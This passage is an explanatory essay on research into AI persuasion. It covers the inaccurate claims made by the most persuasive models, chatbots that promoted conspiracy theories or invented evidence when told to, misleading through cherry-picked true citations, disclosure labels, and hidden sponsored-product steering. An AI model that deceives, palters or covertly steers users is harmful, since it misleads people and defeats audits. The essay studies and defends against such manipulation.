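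Training had a similar effect. When the researchers made open models pick whichever reply a second model predicted would be most persuasive, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average was about six claims, with 16% inaccurate. The most persuasive conditions therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

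Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the inaccuracy was a by-product of making more claims and did not itself persuade people. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference to persuasion. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. That test is weak, though, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

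The 2025 experiments didn't vary the number of claims by itself, so something else about fact-heavy conversations could have persuaded people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. The researchers then gave the debaters extra coaching and limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. The AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits changed more than the number of claims, but people's ratings of the AI fell most on how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned.

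Participants hardly noticed when the claims were false. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (r = 0.05). They had little time to check, since a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and spending one minute on each of 37 claims would have taken 37 minutes.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The initial effect may still matter if the conversation takes place the week before an election.

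### Does the truth have an advantage?

Persuading people with facts can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. In two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than among people who discussed something unrelated. In the first experiment, the reduction had not measurably faded after two months.

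To find out why this worked, the same three researchers removed possible causes one at a time (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). The effect persisted when they presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies or replaced the dialogue with a single tailored message. It weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments. Since shorter replies worked about as well, the relevance of the evidence may have mattered more here than the amount.

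An AI can sometimes give good reasons without many facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran similar conversations in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about seven points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about six compared with reading a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution until more was known.

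*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) suggests that these conversations correct particular beliefs without teaching people to judge claims for themselves.

An AI arguing for a conspiracy theory can use the same method. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for it or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. Three of the studies used versions of GPT-4o:

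| | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard model | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard model told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

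In the first two studies, the AI was about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. Telling it to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to correct largely intact. Part of that reduction came from conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the false belief as instructed, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the false belief, the accuracy instruction reduced its effect on what people believed by only about a third.

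The truth did have some advantages. In the first study, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Belief also fell below its starting level after a second conversation revealed the deception and rebutted the false claims. But people misled by a chatbot in everyday life don't usually get that second conversation.

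A fourth study compared newer models whose instructions allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. The outcome depended much more on how the developer had trained the model than on participants' ability to recognize a bad argument.

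### Every source real, the picture false

Even the model instructed to use only accurate claims raised belief in conspiracy theories somewhat. Costello and colleagues attribute this to "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. In the first two studies, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations promoting a theory with the most accurate claims.

People did this long before chatbots. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a conservative German newspaper's story about a poll on the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that only half of respondents considered ARD's programmes politically balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left, but it omitted the 19% who thought they leaned right. An attentive reader could notice that the figures don't add up to 100%, but most omissions leave no such clue.

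Scientific evidence offers many more opportunities. Suppose that the memory supplement in the earlier example does nothing, and that researchers have tested it in 120 trials instead of ten. By the usual statistical standard, about 5% of those trials will show a significant difference by chance, and half of these will favour the supplement. That makes three trials in which people who took it did better. A tool that promotes the supplement can report that three randomised trials found higher memory scores than with a placebo, and link to all three. A user who wanted to check the answer could try several things:

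| Check | What the user finds |
|---|---|
| Open the links | Three working pages, all on the subject |
| Compare the answer with the pages | Full support for every sentence |
| Look for a flaw in the reasoning | No contradiction or false step |
| Judge the quality of the sources | Randomised trials from scientific journals |
| Search for the supplement and "memory" | Possibly the same three trials |
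| Look for a review of all the trials | 117 trials that found no benefit |

Only the last check reliably exposes the problem, and it requires the user to suspect that something is missing. This answer would score 100% in an audit of citation support, so better citations alone would not prevent this kind of manipulation. A large body of research doesn't protect users either. With 1,200 trials of the same useless supplement, the tool could cite about 30.

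Automated fact-checkers also have trouble detecting omissions. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tests language models as judges of claims and lets them return a verdict of conflicting evidence, which also covers claims that are literally true but leave out important context. The models use such verdicts too seldom. A judge also needs the missing evidence to detect an omission, so one that sees only the answer and its three cited trials has no grounds for objecting.

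### Telling users who is talking, and why

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The experiments suggest that such disclosure does little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by almost ten points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8.

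Earlier findings were mixed. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in one experiment judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it, so measuring their opinions before and after is a better test of persuasion.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do can have a much larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 people in Britain talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

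| | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they had been talking to an AI. The fuller notice halved the effect, but it disclosed several things at once. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its purpose could put people off more than learning that it has a purpose.

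That might explain why a similar warning had no such effect in *Just the Facts*. Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, and it still did. This group had only 132 people, though that was nearly enough for a good chance of detecting a halving of the AI's effect. The warning didn't mention concealment, and the AI responded to each person's own evidence instead of working for a campaign.

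It is also unclear whether a notice about a chatbot's aims makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how much people's views changed, not whether they resisted false claims more than true ones. A health service that disclosed its chatbot's aim of promoting vaccination might also lose half its influence, even if all the chatbot's claims were accurate.

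Disclosure may matter less when people are shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When the researchers added a "Sponsored" label and a warning to the chatbot, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

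Part of the explanation may be that choosing a novel has no wrong answer, so someone who likes the sound of a sponsored book can reasonably take it, whether or not it is labelled. But only 22.3% of people with the unlabelled chatbot reported noticing any bias, so most didn't know there was a bias to consider. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intentions, 14.6% reported noticing bias. Hiding them also made the chatbot less effective, though 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book.

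### Can outsiders check what users don't?

Even if users rarely check a chatbot's reasons and sources, others, such as journalists and regulators, can. They can judge whether its conclusions are right without seeing the reasons and sources, but having them also lets them find out what the chatbot bases its conclusions on. The prospect of such an audit might also discourage companies from building tools that mislead.

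The experiments support this for false claims. The software that Hackenburg and colleagues used to check claims in their 2025 experiments agreed closely with professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = 0.84). It showed that the most persuasive models were less accurate, which people would probably have missed during a conversation. If the models had only asserted their conclusions, there would have been far less to check.

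Selective citation is harder to audit, because an auditor who checks the claims one by one will find nothing wrong. The auditor has to know what evidence the tool left out and judge whether it belonged in the answer. One approach is to ask the tool many pairs of opposite questions, such as what supports a policy and what counts against it, and see whether it treats both sides alike. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several kinds of bias that this comparison might reveal, including a focus on one side's successes and the other side's failures. But people can disagree with the auditor about what a fair answer would include, especially in politics.

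An auditor can also see patterns that no single user could. In the bookshop experiment, anyone who chose a sponsored book might have chosen it anyway. But over 100 conversations, about 20 people would choose a sponsored book without any steering, while about 41 did so even with the chatbot that hid its intentions. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. To find it, an auditor would need records of the conversations and a list of the sponsored books, and the chatbot's answers contain neither. Salvi and colleagues warn that such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

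A reasoning trace is a poor substitute for access to a chatbot's instructions, because traces often leave out what influenced an answer. A company's statement of its chatbot's purpose may also be misleading, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be legally binding and open to audit. Citations and explanations make an outside audit more informative, but the auditor still needs to see the chatbot's instructions.

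Even a successful audit may come too late for the people a tool has already misled. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked when they reached each person within minutes and addressed the specific claims that person had heard. An audit report published months later would reach few of the people the tool had misled, though it could lead the company to change the tool before it misled others.
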